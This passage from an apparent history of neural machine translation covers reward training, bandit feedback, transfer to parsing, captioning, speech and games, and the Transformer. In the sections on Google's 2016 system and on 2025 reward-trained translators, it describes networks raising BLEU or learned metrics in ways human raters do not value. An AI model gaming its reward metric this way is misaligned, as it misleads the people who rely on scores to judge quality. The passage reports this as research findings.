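Training by reward raised the average score of a single English–French network from 38.95 BLEU to 39.92. The English–German score fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had improved by about 0.4 on development data. Wu and colleagues then combined eight English–French networks and asked people to rate translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

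| English–French system | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Eight networks, maximum likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Eight networks after reward training | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

The BLEU score was a record, but the human rating did not improve. Wu and colleagues gave three possible explanations: 500 sentences may have been too few, a gain of 0.81 BLEU may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not measure what people value in a translation.

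Between the phrase-based system and the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU should have added roughly 0.14 to the rating. Noise in the ratings could easily hide a difference that small, so the experiment does not establish that reward training was useless. Shen's two evaluators did see an improvement, though BLEU had risen by several points there. On the other hand, a network trained to raise a word-overlap score will raise it in ways that readers don't care about, as the headline network did with ROUGE. The third explanation is probably at least part of the answer.

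Reward training also had less to fix because Google's decoder already used two simple formulas to correct for translations that were too short or skipped part of the source. Without these corrections, reward training raised BLEU on development data from 30.3 to 32.0. With the best correction settings for each network, it raised BLEU only from 31.4 to 32.2. Reward training had taught the network to cover the whole sentence, which the formulas could mostly do without it.

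Wu and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning step might be improving only the metric, and they left it out of their experiments on Google's production data. The neural models that beat the old service in those tests were therefore trained only by supervised learning.

### Did the reward do anything?

Gains from reinforcement learning stayed small when researchers moved from LSTMs to the Transformer. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, a Microsoft project, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) tried several versions of REINFORCE on three large translation tasks. The best version raised English–German from 27.02 to 27.23 BLEU, English–Chinese from 34.12 to 34.47 and Chinese–English from 24.29 to 24.72.

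Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that even these gains did not come from the reward. They trained a German–English Transformer with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

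This result is strange because the network should learn nothing from a constant reward, which drops out of the average gradient for the same reason that a baseline does. But the cancellation needs many samples. Suppose the network gives its most probable word a probability of 0.9. In ten samples, it will on average choose that word nine times, raising the word's score by 0.1 each time, and choose another word once, lowering the score by 0.9. These changes add up to zero, but the same source sentence and partial translation rarely occur together more than a few times in training, so in most situations the score only rises. The most probable words then become more probable, whatever they are. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect, and other researchers had already found that sharper distributions alone can improve generated text.

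They also tested whether REINFORCE could move the correct word into first place. In simulations with a vocabulary of 30,715 subword units, a correct word that started in second place reached first, but one that started third or fourth did not within 100,000 updates. Words that started lower had barely risen after a million. In real translation, when the network's first choice was wrong, the correct word was in fourth place or lower about half the time. These results suggest that reward training can correct few errors beyond those where the correct word is already close to first place.

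A more theoretical criticism of minimum risk training is that it does not maximise the expected reward, because it spreads probability only among the sampled candidates. Choshen and colleagues constructed a case with three possible outputs and one adjustable parameter, where the best setting is 0.25 but the method settles at about 0.295.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the critics had tested reward training where there was little to learn. They compared a network that had already trained on TED talks and received rewards for translating the same talks again with one that had trained on general WMT data and had to adapt to TED talks using rewards alone. They scored both with BLEU on German–English talks.

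| Training | Network already trained on talks | Network new to talks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the talks | | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the reward raised scores by more than four points with an average baseline and by almost seven with minimum risk training. The constant reward lowered scores, and even with a lower learning rate it gained only 0.09 points over the starting network. Yet it sharpened the network's distributions more than any other method in the table, so sharpening cannot explain the gains. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that correct words could rise from low ranks, especially when the network sampled more varied words or used a baseline.

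The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found gains of about half a point or less on familiar material, and Choshen and colleagues' control experiment shows that such a small rise in BLEU after reward training does not prove that the reward caused it. But the experiment with new material contradicts Choshen and colleagues' broader claim that gains come mostly from effects unrelated to the reward. The one remaining direct conflict is over baselines. Subtracting a constant baseline stopped Choshen and colleagues' network from learning, whereas an average baseline nearly doubled the gain for Kiegeland and Kreutzer. The most likely reason is again that the first network had almost nothing left to learn once the sharpening stopped.

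Minimum risk training had the weakest theoretical justification of the reward methods in the reply, but it got the best results. It used five samples per sentence while the others used one, which may explain much of its lead.

The last row of the table shows that supervised training on the same talks beat every kind of reward. The BLEU rewards were computed from reference translations, so anyone able to compute them could have trained on the references directly. Reward training makes practical sense when no reference is available but someone can judge how good the output is.

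### Learning from people's ratings

People can judge a translation much faster than they can write one, and websites can collect these judgments from users at almost no cost. Facebook, for instance, let readers rate its machine translations from one to five stars. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) studied whether a network could learn from such ratings. In a "bandit" problem, the learner receives a reward only for the choice it made. Here the network produces one translation and receives a score for it, but no information about what other translations would have scored.

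Simulated raters took the place of an expensive trial with people. Their ratings were BLEU scores, made less reliable in ways that imitate human judgment. Some raters could give only a few different scores, some were consistently harsh or generous, and some were erratic. The amount of randomness was based on real ratings of 7,200 sentences, in which a translation averaging 50 out of 100 could easily get anything between 20 and 80 from one person.

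The Montreal actor–critic method failed under these conditions because the critic no longer had a reference translation or a reward for each word. Nguyen and colleagues simplified the critic's task to predicting the reward to expect from the partial translation so far. They subtracted this prediction from the actual rating, as a baseline that changed from word to word. The network then improved on its supervised starting point, and realistic amounts of noise in the ratings did little harm. However, the simulated noise depended only on a translation's quality, whereas real raters may all misjudge the same sentences, for example when they don't understand the source.

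*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, a 2018 paper, reported the first trial with real users. It used about 148,000 star ratings that visitors to an e-commerce site had given to some 70,000 translated product titles. Learning from these ratings failed, although the same methods had worked with simulated ratings of similar text. The researchers therefore blamed the quality of the ratings and turned to signals from how people used the site's search.

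For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler therefore collected far fewer ratings, with much more care. Sixteen students who knew German and English well rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and fourteen others chose the better of two translations. Some items were repeated to check whether each rater was consistent.

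Raters were hardly more consistent when comparing translations than when scoring them on a five-point scale, although many people expect comparisons to be easier. Agreement between raters was only 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for scores, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five-point scores have the advantage that a program can correct for a rater who is always strict. That correction raised agreement on the scores to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51.

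Eight hundred ratings are too few to train a translator directly. Kreutzer and colleagues instead used them to train a small network to predict the rating of any translation, then used its predictions as rewards, generating as many as the translator's training required. BLEU improved by more than one point. Together, the two trials make unreliable ratings a plausible reason for the earlier failure. They do not prove that 800 careful ratings train a translator better than 148,000 careless ones, because the trials also differed in text and method. Work on reinforcement-learning agents had used the same approach the year before, training a reward model on human judgments and then using it to train another network. This later became a standard way to train chatbots.

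### Reward-trained translators of 2025 and 2026

Researchers returned to training translators by reward once large language models had learned to translate. MT-R1-Zero, which Zhaopeng Feng and colleagues published in April 2025, took its name and approach from DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through rewards without supervised examples of reasoning. Feng's team rewarded versions of the language model Qwen2.5 for their translations without first fine-tuning them on parallel text. Tencent's Hunyuan-MT followed in September 2025 and Google's TranslateGemma in January 2026. Both had supervised training on translations before reward training. Google's researchers had left out reward training in 2016.

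The algorithm changed least. MT-R1-Zero and Hunyuan-MT use group relative policy optimization, which samples several translations of a sentence and gives each one the value

(reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

If four translations receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The best translation then gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4 and the other two get 0. The method also limits how far one update can move the model, but it is essentially REINFORCE with a baseline computed from sampled translations of the same sentence, much like the average reward of 15 translations that Google subtracted in 2016.

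The reward changed more. MT-R1-Zero trained separate versions on BLEU, on the learned metric COMETKiwi, and on both. Hunyuan-MT combined a related metric, XCOMET, with scores from another language model and a check on technical terms. TranslateGemma used several reward models, including MetricX-QE, which scores a translation without a reference, and AutoMQM, which marks individual errors. The learned metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, so they serve the same purpose as Kreutzer's small rating predictor but learn from far more data. They can score a good paraphrase highly when BLEU would mark it down. The danger that Google ran into remains, because a translator can learn to score well on a metric in ways that people would not notice or like. MT-R1-Zero's versions tended to do best on the kind of metric used as their reward.

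The biggest change was in the starting model. Google's 2016 network was trained only on sentence pairs, whereas the 2025 models were trained on enormous amounts of text in many languages before reinforcement learning began. If REINFORCE mainly promotes words the model already ranks near the top, as Choshen's simulations suggest, a better starting model gives it more good translations to promote. But the better model and the better reward arrived together, so comparing the 2016 and 2025 systems cannot show how much each contributed.

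## The same networks on other tasks

Within two years of the first encoder–decoder papers, researchers had trained similar networks to parse sentences, caption photographs, chat and transcribe speech. These systems shared a design and a training procedure, but each was a separate network with its own weights and training data, so the captioning network, for example, could not translate.

This is method transfer, in which the same architecture and procedure work on a new task when a network is trained from scratch on examples of that task. Model transfer is a stronger result, in which an already trained network performs a task, or handles a kind of text, that it wasn't directly trained on.

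### What stayed fixed and what each task supplied

Stahlberg points out that all neural translation models compute the probability of an output as a product with one factor for each symbol. If the input is a photograph instead of a sentence, the same product gives the probability of a caption.

Models for the other tasks also used this product. They were trained by maximum likelihood and usually produced their output with beam search. For each task, researchers had to find training examples, turn the input into vectors and represent the output as a sequence. The table compares four new tasks with Google's 2014 translator.

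| Task | Input | Output | Training examples | Added for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | English sentence | French words | 12 million sentence pairs | reversed source |
| Parsing | English sentence | brackets and labels | 40,000 hand-parsed sentences, later 11 million mostly machine-parsed ones | trees written as sequences |
| Captioning | photograph | English words | 82,783 photographs with five captions each | image network as encoder |
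| Conversation | what someone has just said | reply | 62 million sentences of film subtitles | nothing |
| Speech | 100 vectors per second of sound | letters | 3 million recordings | encoder that shortens the input |

### Parsing as translation

A constituency parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. "She is tired" consists of a noun phrase ("she") and a verb phrase ("is tired"), which contains an adjective phrase ("tired"). Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, wrote such trees as sequences that a translation network could produce. In their notation, with XX standing for each word, this sentence becomes

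(S (NP XX )NP (VP XX (ADJP XX )ADJP )VP )S

The output vocabulary had only 128 symbols. Nothing in the network forced the brackets to match, but a network trained on the hand-parsed sentences left them unmatched in only 1.5% of cases, and a program then added the missing ones.

Researchers score parsers by F1, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the parser's phrases that are in the human tree, and the human tree's phrases that the parser found. These are the results on Wall Street Journal text.

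| Parser | Training data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 40,000 hand-parsed sentences | below 70 |
| LSTM with attention | same | 88.3 |
| Five LSTMs with attention | same | 90.5 |
| BerkeleyParser, a conventional parser | same | 90.4 |
| LSTM without attention | about 7 million sentences parsed by BerkeleyParser, plus hand-parsed ones | 90.5 |
| LSTM with attention | about 11 million sentences on which two parsers agreed, plus hand-parsed ones | 92.5 |
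| Best earlier ensemble | hand-parsed and unlabelled text | 92.4 |

The 2014 translation design failed at parsing when trained on the small dataset. Either adding attention or using a far larger training set fixed this. Existing parsers, the kind of program the network was meant to replace, produced the larger set. The network's record score therefore depended on programs with a built-in concept of a tree, which the network itself lacked. It beat those parsers partly because Vinyals and colleagues kept only sentences that two parsers had analysed identically, which removed many of the parsers' errors.

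Reversing the input raised the score of Google's translator by 4.7 BLEU points but added only about 0.2 to the parser's F1, probably because attention already provided most of the same benefit.

Later parsers no longer needed the machine-parsed text. *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018) replaced a parser's LSTM encoder with one built on attention. The new parser scored 93.55 when trained only on the hand-parsed trees, and word representations pre-trained on other text raised this to 95.13.

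### Captions for photographs

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) replaced the encoder with a convolutional network already trained to classify photographs. This network turned each photograph into a vector, which the LSTM received once, before the first word. When the LSTM received the vector at every step, the captions got worse because the captioning model fitted noise in the images. The researchers retrained only the top layer of the image network, so captioning was partly model transfer, in which features learned for naming objects also helped to describe scenes.

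On the Flickr30k photographs, the network scored 66 on a version of BLEU that counts only single words, against 56 for the best earlier system and 68 for people. On COCO, a larger collection, it scored 27.7 on ordinary BLEU, against 21.7 for people. But human raters, scoring captions from 1 to 4 on a smaller Flickr collection, gave the network's an average of 2.37 and those written by people 3.89. The network's captions for COCO averaged 2.72.

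The network's top-ranked caption also appeared word for word in the training data 80% of the time. Choosing a suitable caption was still not easy, since a nearest-neighbour method scored only 9.9 BLEU on COCO. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) reported in a follow-up, also titled *Show and Tell*, that an improved version of the network shared first place with a Microsoft Research team in a 2015 captioning contest.

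### Conversation and summaries

In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) treated a remark as the source sentence and the reply as its translation. They trained one network on 30 million words of chats from an IT helpdesk and another on film subtitles. The subtitles did not identify the speakers, so Vinyals and Le treated every sentence as a reply to the one before, even though one character often speaks several in a row.

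Both networks predicted text much better than n-gram models, with perplexities of 8 against 18 on the helpdesk chats and 17 against 28 on the subtitles. The helpdesk network could sometimes guide a user through a login problem. The subtitle network gave the right number of legs for a cat, but answered three for a spider and seventy-two for ten minus two. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job and a doctor when asked what it did.

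Four people compared the subtitle network with CleverBot, a rule-based chatbot, on 200 questions. At least three of them preferred the network on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60. The rest were ties or disagreements. CleverBot was a weak baseline. For example, when asked whether cats can fly, it asked for the name of the user's husband.

Vinyals and Le thought that conversation was harder than translation and that their training objective was wrong for it. They trained the network to predict the next sentence, but people talk to exchange information over a whole conversation. Conversation also has far more acceptable outputs, since a source sentence determines most of its translation but "what do you do?" has thousands of good answers. A network trained on the lines of many film characters may therefore answer the same question differently at different times.

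Summarisation needed more changes to the networks. In *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2020), Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues describe early networks that got facts wrong, could not handle rare words and repeated themselves when they summarised long articles. Other researchers let the decoder copy words from the article and added a record of what it had already covered. Translation researchers had found similar remedies for unknown and skipped words.

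### Speech recognition

Conventional speech recognisers combined separately trained models of sounds, pronunciation and language, much as phrase-based translators combined their parts. Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015), in *Listen, Attend and Spell*, trained one network to turn sound directly into letters. They used 2,000 hours of Google voice searches, which averaged about 2.4 seconds each. The encoder received one vector every hundredth of a second, or about 240 for an average search, far more than the number of words in a typical sentence.

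Three of the encoder's layers each joined neighbouring vectors in pairs, shortening the input from 240 vectors to 30. Without this step, the error rate was still much higher after a month of training. A version without attention memorised the training transcripts and ignored the audio.

The table gives word error rates: the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript.

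| System | Clean recordings | Noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional recogniser | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Listen, Attend and Spell | 16.2 | 19.0 |
| With sampling in training | 14.1 | 16.5 |
| With sampling and a language model | 10.3 | 12.0 |

"Sampling", a remedy for exposure bias, meant that 10% of the time during training the decoder received a letter drawn from its own predictions instead of the correct previous letter. The language model was the n-gram model from the conventional recogniser, and it was used to rerank the network's 32 best transcripts. Even with this help, the network had a higher error rate than the conventional recogniser. It was closer to doing better than its score suggests, because choosing the best of the 32 transcripts every time would have given an error rate of 4.3%. According to *Attention based end to end Speech Recognition for Voice Search* (2021), which applied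 the design to Hindi, later improvements produced the best results on Google's voice-search task.

Reward training also improved speech recognition. In *Sequence-to-Sequence ASR Optimization via Reinforcement Learning*, Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2017) trained a similar network by maximum likelihood, then rewarded each letter according to how much closer it brought the output to the correct transcript. On the smaller of their two datasets, the share of wrong letters fell from 17.68% to 13.90%.

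### LSTM agents in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Bakker's maze agent of 2001 had three LSTM cells. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that played the team game Dota 2 and had 4,096 LSTM cells in a single layer. This layer held 84% of the network's 159 million weights. A player can see only the parts of the map near the team's own units and buildings, so the agent needed a memory for the same reason as Bakker's. At each of roughly 20,000 steps per game, it received about 16,000 numbers and chose among at least 8,000 actions.

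The agent learned by playing against its current self 80% of the time and against older versions the rest of the time. It earned rewards for winning and for intermediate gains such as collecting resources. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, is an actor–critic method, like the one used in Montreal's 2016 translation experiment. Training passed errors back through only 16 steps, about two seconds of play, so the LSTM got no direct correction for forgetting something it would need minutes later.

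In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those. It could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it followed hand-written rules to decide which items to buy.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, another game with hidden information. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues used a deep LSTM to keep track of what the agent had seen. Other parts of the design came from work on language. The agent compared units using self-attention, the mechanism of the Transformer, a network designed for translation. It also chose each action in parts, such as the type of action, the units to carry it out and the target, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. A decoder produces words in the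 same way, and the researchers cited Mikolov's recurrent language model for this method.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which put it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then took it above 99.8%. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human games reached a test rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for the full method. Like the translation networks trained with MIXER, AlphaStar needed supervised learning before rewards became useful. The idea need not have come from translation, because AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had also started from human games.

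The Dota 2 and StarCraft agents used LSTMs, as neural translation systems did, and some of the same people worked on them. Sutskever co-wrote the Dota 2 paper, and Vinyals led the StarCraft one. Neither agent started with a translation model's weights or learned from parallel text.

The trained agents were highly specialised. The version in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) could play only one of the game's three races, on one map. DeepMind noted that the same training would work for any race, and later trained a separate main agent for each. It also hoped that the network design would help with translation and language modelling, and in October DeepMind (2019) said it expected its methods to apply to many other domains.

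OpenAI reused trained weights within one game, Dota 2. Berner and colleagues moved the agent's weights into a changed network or a new version of the game more than twenty times in ten months, and continued training each time. They did this once just eight days before the match with OG, when starting again would have been impossible.

### One network for many languages

Google provided the clearest early case of model transfer in translation. It supported over 100 languages and would have needed about 10,000 networks to translate directly between every pair, or over 200 if all translation went through English. In *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016) trained one network on several language pairs at once. They kept the same architecture and added a symbol at the start of each source sentence to indicate the target language. The network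 had to recognise the source language by itself.

Sharing one network among language pairs lowered some scores slightly and raised others. A network with 255 million weights translated twelve language pairs and scored on average 1.72 BLEU points lower than separate networks with three billion weights in total. A larger version with 650 million weights scored only 0.76 points lower. French–English gained up to 1.27 points when it shared a network with German–English. When one network translated English into both French and German, English–French lost between 0.8 and 2.1 points.

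The network could also translate between two languages without having been trained on that pair, which is called zero-shot translation. Johnson and colleagues tested this with translation from Portuguese to Spanish.

| Portuguese–Spanish system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, translating through English | 28.99 |
| Neural, translating through English | 30.91 |
| Neural, trained on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.50 |
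| Zero-shot, trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish | 21.62 |
| Zero-shot, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |
| The same network after brief training on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.77 |

Zero-shot translation worked, though it scored six points below neural translation through English and four below the phrase-based system. From Spanish to Japanese, a much more distant pair, it scored 9.14, about half of the 18.00 for translation through English. In practice it was mainly useful as a starting point for further training. The last network in the table beat the one trained only on Portuguese–Spanish pairs, although it used less than a tenth as many of them.

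A network trained to translate Portuguese into English and English into Spanish could also translate Portuguese into Spanish, a pair that was not in its training data. The encoder turned each sentence into vectors, and the decoder learned to produce Spanish from the vectors of English sentences. If Portuguese sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors, the decoder can produce Spanish from them too. The training objective does not require this similarity, but sharing one set of weights makes it more likely.

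Johnson and colleagues looked for such a shared representation in a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They took 74 sentences that existed in all three languages, translated them in all six directions, and plotted the 9,978 context vectors that attention produced. The vectors grouped by meaning rather than by language, including those from translations between Japanese and Korean, a pair absent from the training data.

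In the Portuguese–Spanish network, however, many zero-shot translations formed a cluster separate from the language pairs it had trained on, and these translations tended to be worse. BLEU scores tended to fall as a translation's vectors got further from those of a trained pair, with a correlation of −0.42. This correlation is better evidence for the explanation than the plots are, because compressing a thousand dimensions into three can distort distances, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in quality.

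### Trained translators on unfamiliar text

Koehn and Knowles tested how well neural and phrase-based systems translate text on subjects they weren't trained on. They trained German–English systems of both types on each of five kinds of text and tested every system on all five. The columns show the training text and the rows show the test text. Each cell gives the neural BLEU score, then the phrase-based one.

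| Tested on | Law | Medical | IT | Koran | Subtitles | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 31.1 / 34.4 | 3.9 / 10.2 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.4 / 1.8 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| Medical | 12.1 / 18.2 | 39.4 / 43.5 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 9.3 / 17.8 | 45.1 / 42.2 |
| IT | 3.5 / 6.9 | 2.0 / 8.5 | 42.1 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 9.2 / 13.6 | 35.3 / 44.7 |
| Koran | 1.3 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 2.0 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 15.9 / 18.8 | 9.0 / 8.4 | 17.9 / 17.9 |
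| Subtitles | 2.8 / 6.0 | 1.4 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 5.5 | 25.9 / 22.1 | 26.4 / 20.8 |

On familiar text, the two methods were about equal, averaging 30.9 and 31.7. On unfamiliar text, both did very badly, but the neural average fell to 3.9 and the phrase-based average to 6.8. The neural system scored lower in 17 of the 20 unfamiliar combinations. These five kinds of text are unusually different from each other, so moving from news to talks, for example, would lower scores less.

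The neural failures were also harder to notice. For "Schaue um dich herum" ("look around you"), the network trained on software texts produced "Switches to paused", and the one trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls". The phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", where the untranslated German words make the error obvious. A phrase-based decoder leaves a word untranslated when its table has no entry for it, whereas the network always has a probable next word. Outside the network's training domain, that word may depend more on the preceding English words than on the source.

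Too little training data had a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of English–Spanish system on portions of a dataset of 385.7 million English words.

| English words in the training data | Neural | Phrase-based |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The phrase-based system rose to 30.4 on the full data when it had a language model trained on much more Spanish, but it still scored below the neural network. Koehn and Knowles estimated that the network overtook phrase-based translation at about 15 million words of training data. When trained on the smallest dataset, the network translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination.

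Within a familiar domain, neural systems handled new words better than phrase-based systems did. In a German–English comparison on news, the network correctly translated 60.1% of the words that were absent from its training data, against 53.2% for the phrase-based system. Many of these words were names that the network only had to copy piece by piece.

Networks for other tasks also lost accuracy on unfamiliar material, though not always as much. A captioning network trained on COCO scored 10 BLEU points lower on Flickr photographs than one trained on Flickr. On a noisier collection it scored 16, while a network trained on that collection scored 28. The LSTM parser, trained almost entirely on news, fell from 92.5 to 84.6 on web text. BerkeleyParser scored about the same there, with 84.4 when trained on hand-parsed text and 84.8 when trained on a large corpus. A parser has an advantage on unfamiliar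 text because its output uses the same 128 symbols even when the input contains new words.

### Does one method lead to one system?

Even if one method can learn many tasks, concluding that one system will soon do them all requires several more assumptions. The experiments support some of these much better than others.

There is good evidence that the method works on many tasks, with some reservations. It set a record in parsing, fell short in speech at first, and was unreliable in conversation. Oriol Vinyals co-wrote the papers on all four new tasks in the table, so they are not independent tests by four groups. Researchers also publish successes more readily than failures, so the list probably makes the method look more general than it was.

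A single system must also learn many skills without one erasing another. Google's network did this for twelve language pairs with a small loss of quality. Koehn and Knowles's network did it for all five kinds of text, beating the specialist networks on three, coming close on law and scoring 6.8 points lower on IT. These experiments covered only translation, but a 2018 project described by Shi and colleagues trained one network on ten language tasks, including translation and summarisation, by presenting them all as questions to answer.

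Someone also has to tell the system which task to perform. Google's language symbol did this, but the network had to learn what each symbol meant from training examples. Adding a symbol for Greek would not have made a network translate into Greek if it had never been trained to do so.

The weakest assumption is that a system will handle tasks for which it has no examples. Zero-shot translation is evidence for it, but the network had been trained on both languages, and translation quality fell by half for a pair of distant languages. Translation systems failed almost completely on a new subject, even in the same two languages.

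A method that works on many tasks therefore makes a single system for all of them possible, but does not make it likely. If the same design can learn every task, researchers can mix the training data, but they still have to collect examples of each task. Sutskever's argument that large networks can succeed also depends on having enough labelled examples. Models trained on general text later became single systems for many tasks, including translation, because their training data was much broader. None of the separate networks of 2014 and 2015 had tested the effect of such broad data.

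## From dedicated translators to general language models, 2017–2026

About nine months after Google released its LSTM translator to the public, eight Google researchers published a network that translated better without any recurrent layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as the Transformer. It replaced the LSTM in translation research within about a year. Larger Transformers trained on general text later learned to translate, and by 2024 some of them ranked above systems built only for translation.

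### What the Transformer kept and what it removed

The Transformer is still an encoder–decoder in which the decoder draws on the encoder's vectors through attention. Vaswani and colleagues also kept maximum-likelihood training, residual connections and Google's length correction in beam search.

They removed the LSTM layers and put self-attention in their place. In self-attention, each word draws on the other words of its own sentence. A layer multiplies every word's vector by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much attention the first word pays to the second, and the first word's new vector is the weighted average of the values. For a whole sentence, this is

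softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each query. In "the dogs that chased the postman yesterday were hungry", the vector for "were" can draw on "dogs" directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry the plural past the five words in between.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores small. If the 64 numbers in a query and a key vary independently around zero with a variance of 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of 8. Two words with scores of 8 and 0 would get weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the softmax function is so flat there that training could hardly change them. Dividing the scores by 8 gives 1 and 0, and the weights become 0.73 and 0.27.

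Each layer runs eight such calculations, called heads, in parallel because a single average would blend different kinds of information. Using one head instead of eight lowered the BLEU score on English–German development data from 25.8 to 24.9, but using 32 heads also gave a lower score than eight.

Self-attention alone ignores word order, so each word would get the same vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added sine and cosine values to each word's vector, with a different set of values for each position in the sentence.

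### Why training became parallel

An LSTM layer cannot process word 20 until it has processed word 19. A GPU is fast because it does thousands of multiplications at once, so processing words in sequence leaves much of its capacity unused. Google's 2016 system ran its layers on separate GPUs, but each layer still worked through the sentence word by word. In a Transformer, every vector in a layer depends only on the layer below, so a GPU can compute them all at once. The number of sequential steps therefore depends on the number of layers, not the length of the sentence.

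The decoder can also work in parallel during training, because the correct translation is already available. To train on "elle est fatiguée", the program feeds in the whole French sentence and masks the later words at each position by setting their attention scores to minus infinity. The network predicts "est" from "elle" and "fatiguée" from "elle est" in the same pass. When it translates a new sentence, it must still produce one subword unit at a time. Google said in 2020 that its service combined a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder, which produced output faster than a Transformer decoder.

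A self-attention layer compares every word with every other word, but for ordinary sentences it needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer. For a sentence of n units, each represented by a vector of d numbers, self-attention takes roughly n²d operations and recurrence takes nd². With 50 units and 512 numbers per vector, that is about 1.3 million operations against 13 million. At that vector size, the advantage disappears once the text is longer than 512 units.

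### Scores on the 2014 test sets

These are BLEU scores on the WMT'14 test sets. ConvS2S was a convolutional network from Facebook.

| System | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM system, one network | 24.6 | 39.92 |
| Google's LSTM system, ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 41.8 |

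The base version trained for 12 hours and the large one for three and a half days, both on one machine with eight GPUs. Google's LSTM network had needed about six days on 96 older GPUs.

On English–German, even the base version of the Transformer beat every earlier ensemble. On English–French, the base version scored below a single LSTM network, and the large version's score is uncertain because the paper's abstract and results table give 41.8 but its text gives 41.0. The lower score would put the large version slightly behind both ensembles.

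Recurrence was probably not the main obstacle to quality, but the slow training of recurrent networks was harder to fix. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) mentions later work in which several of the Transformer's inventors added some of its features to recurrent networks, which then outperformed the original Transformer. Hybrids of the two designs scored even higher.

Almost every system in the WMT 2018 news contest used the Transformer. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a set of tasks for timing AI hardware, still included Google's LSTM translator, but only to represent recurrent networks.

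The Transformer also worked on other tasks when trained from scratch for them. Vaswani and colleagues trained one on the same 40,000 hand-parsed sentences as the LSTM parser of 2014, and it scored 91.3 F1, compared with the LSTM's 88.3.

### Translation by predicting the next word

A language model needs only the decoder half of a Transformer, trained to predict the next subword unit of general text. Given "English: she is tired. French:", a good enough model will continue with a French translation, because that is the most likely next text. Before 2014, Tomáš Mikolov planned something similar, but he meant to train the model on sentences paired with their translations.

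OpenAI tested the idea with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. The table gives BLEU scores on standard WMT test sets. For the scores in the last column, the prompt also contained a few dozen example translations.

| Direction | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 5 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| French–English | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| English–Romanian | not tested | 14.1 | 21.0 |
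| Romanian–English | not tested | 19.9 | 39.5 |

Given example translations, GPT-3 scored close to the 2014 phrase-based baseline's 33.30 on English-to-French translation. It scored much higher when translating into English, which made up about 93% of its training text.

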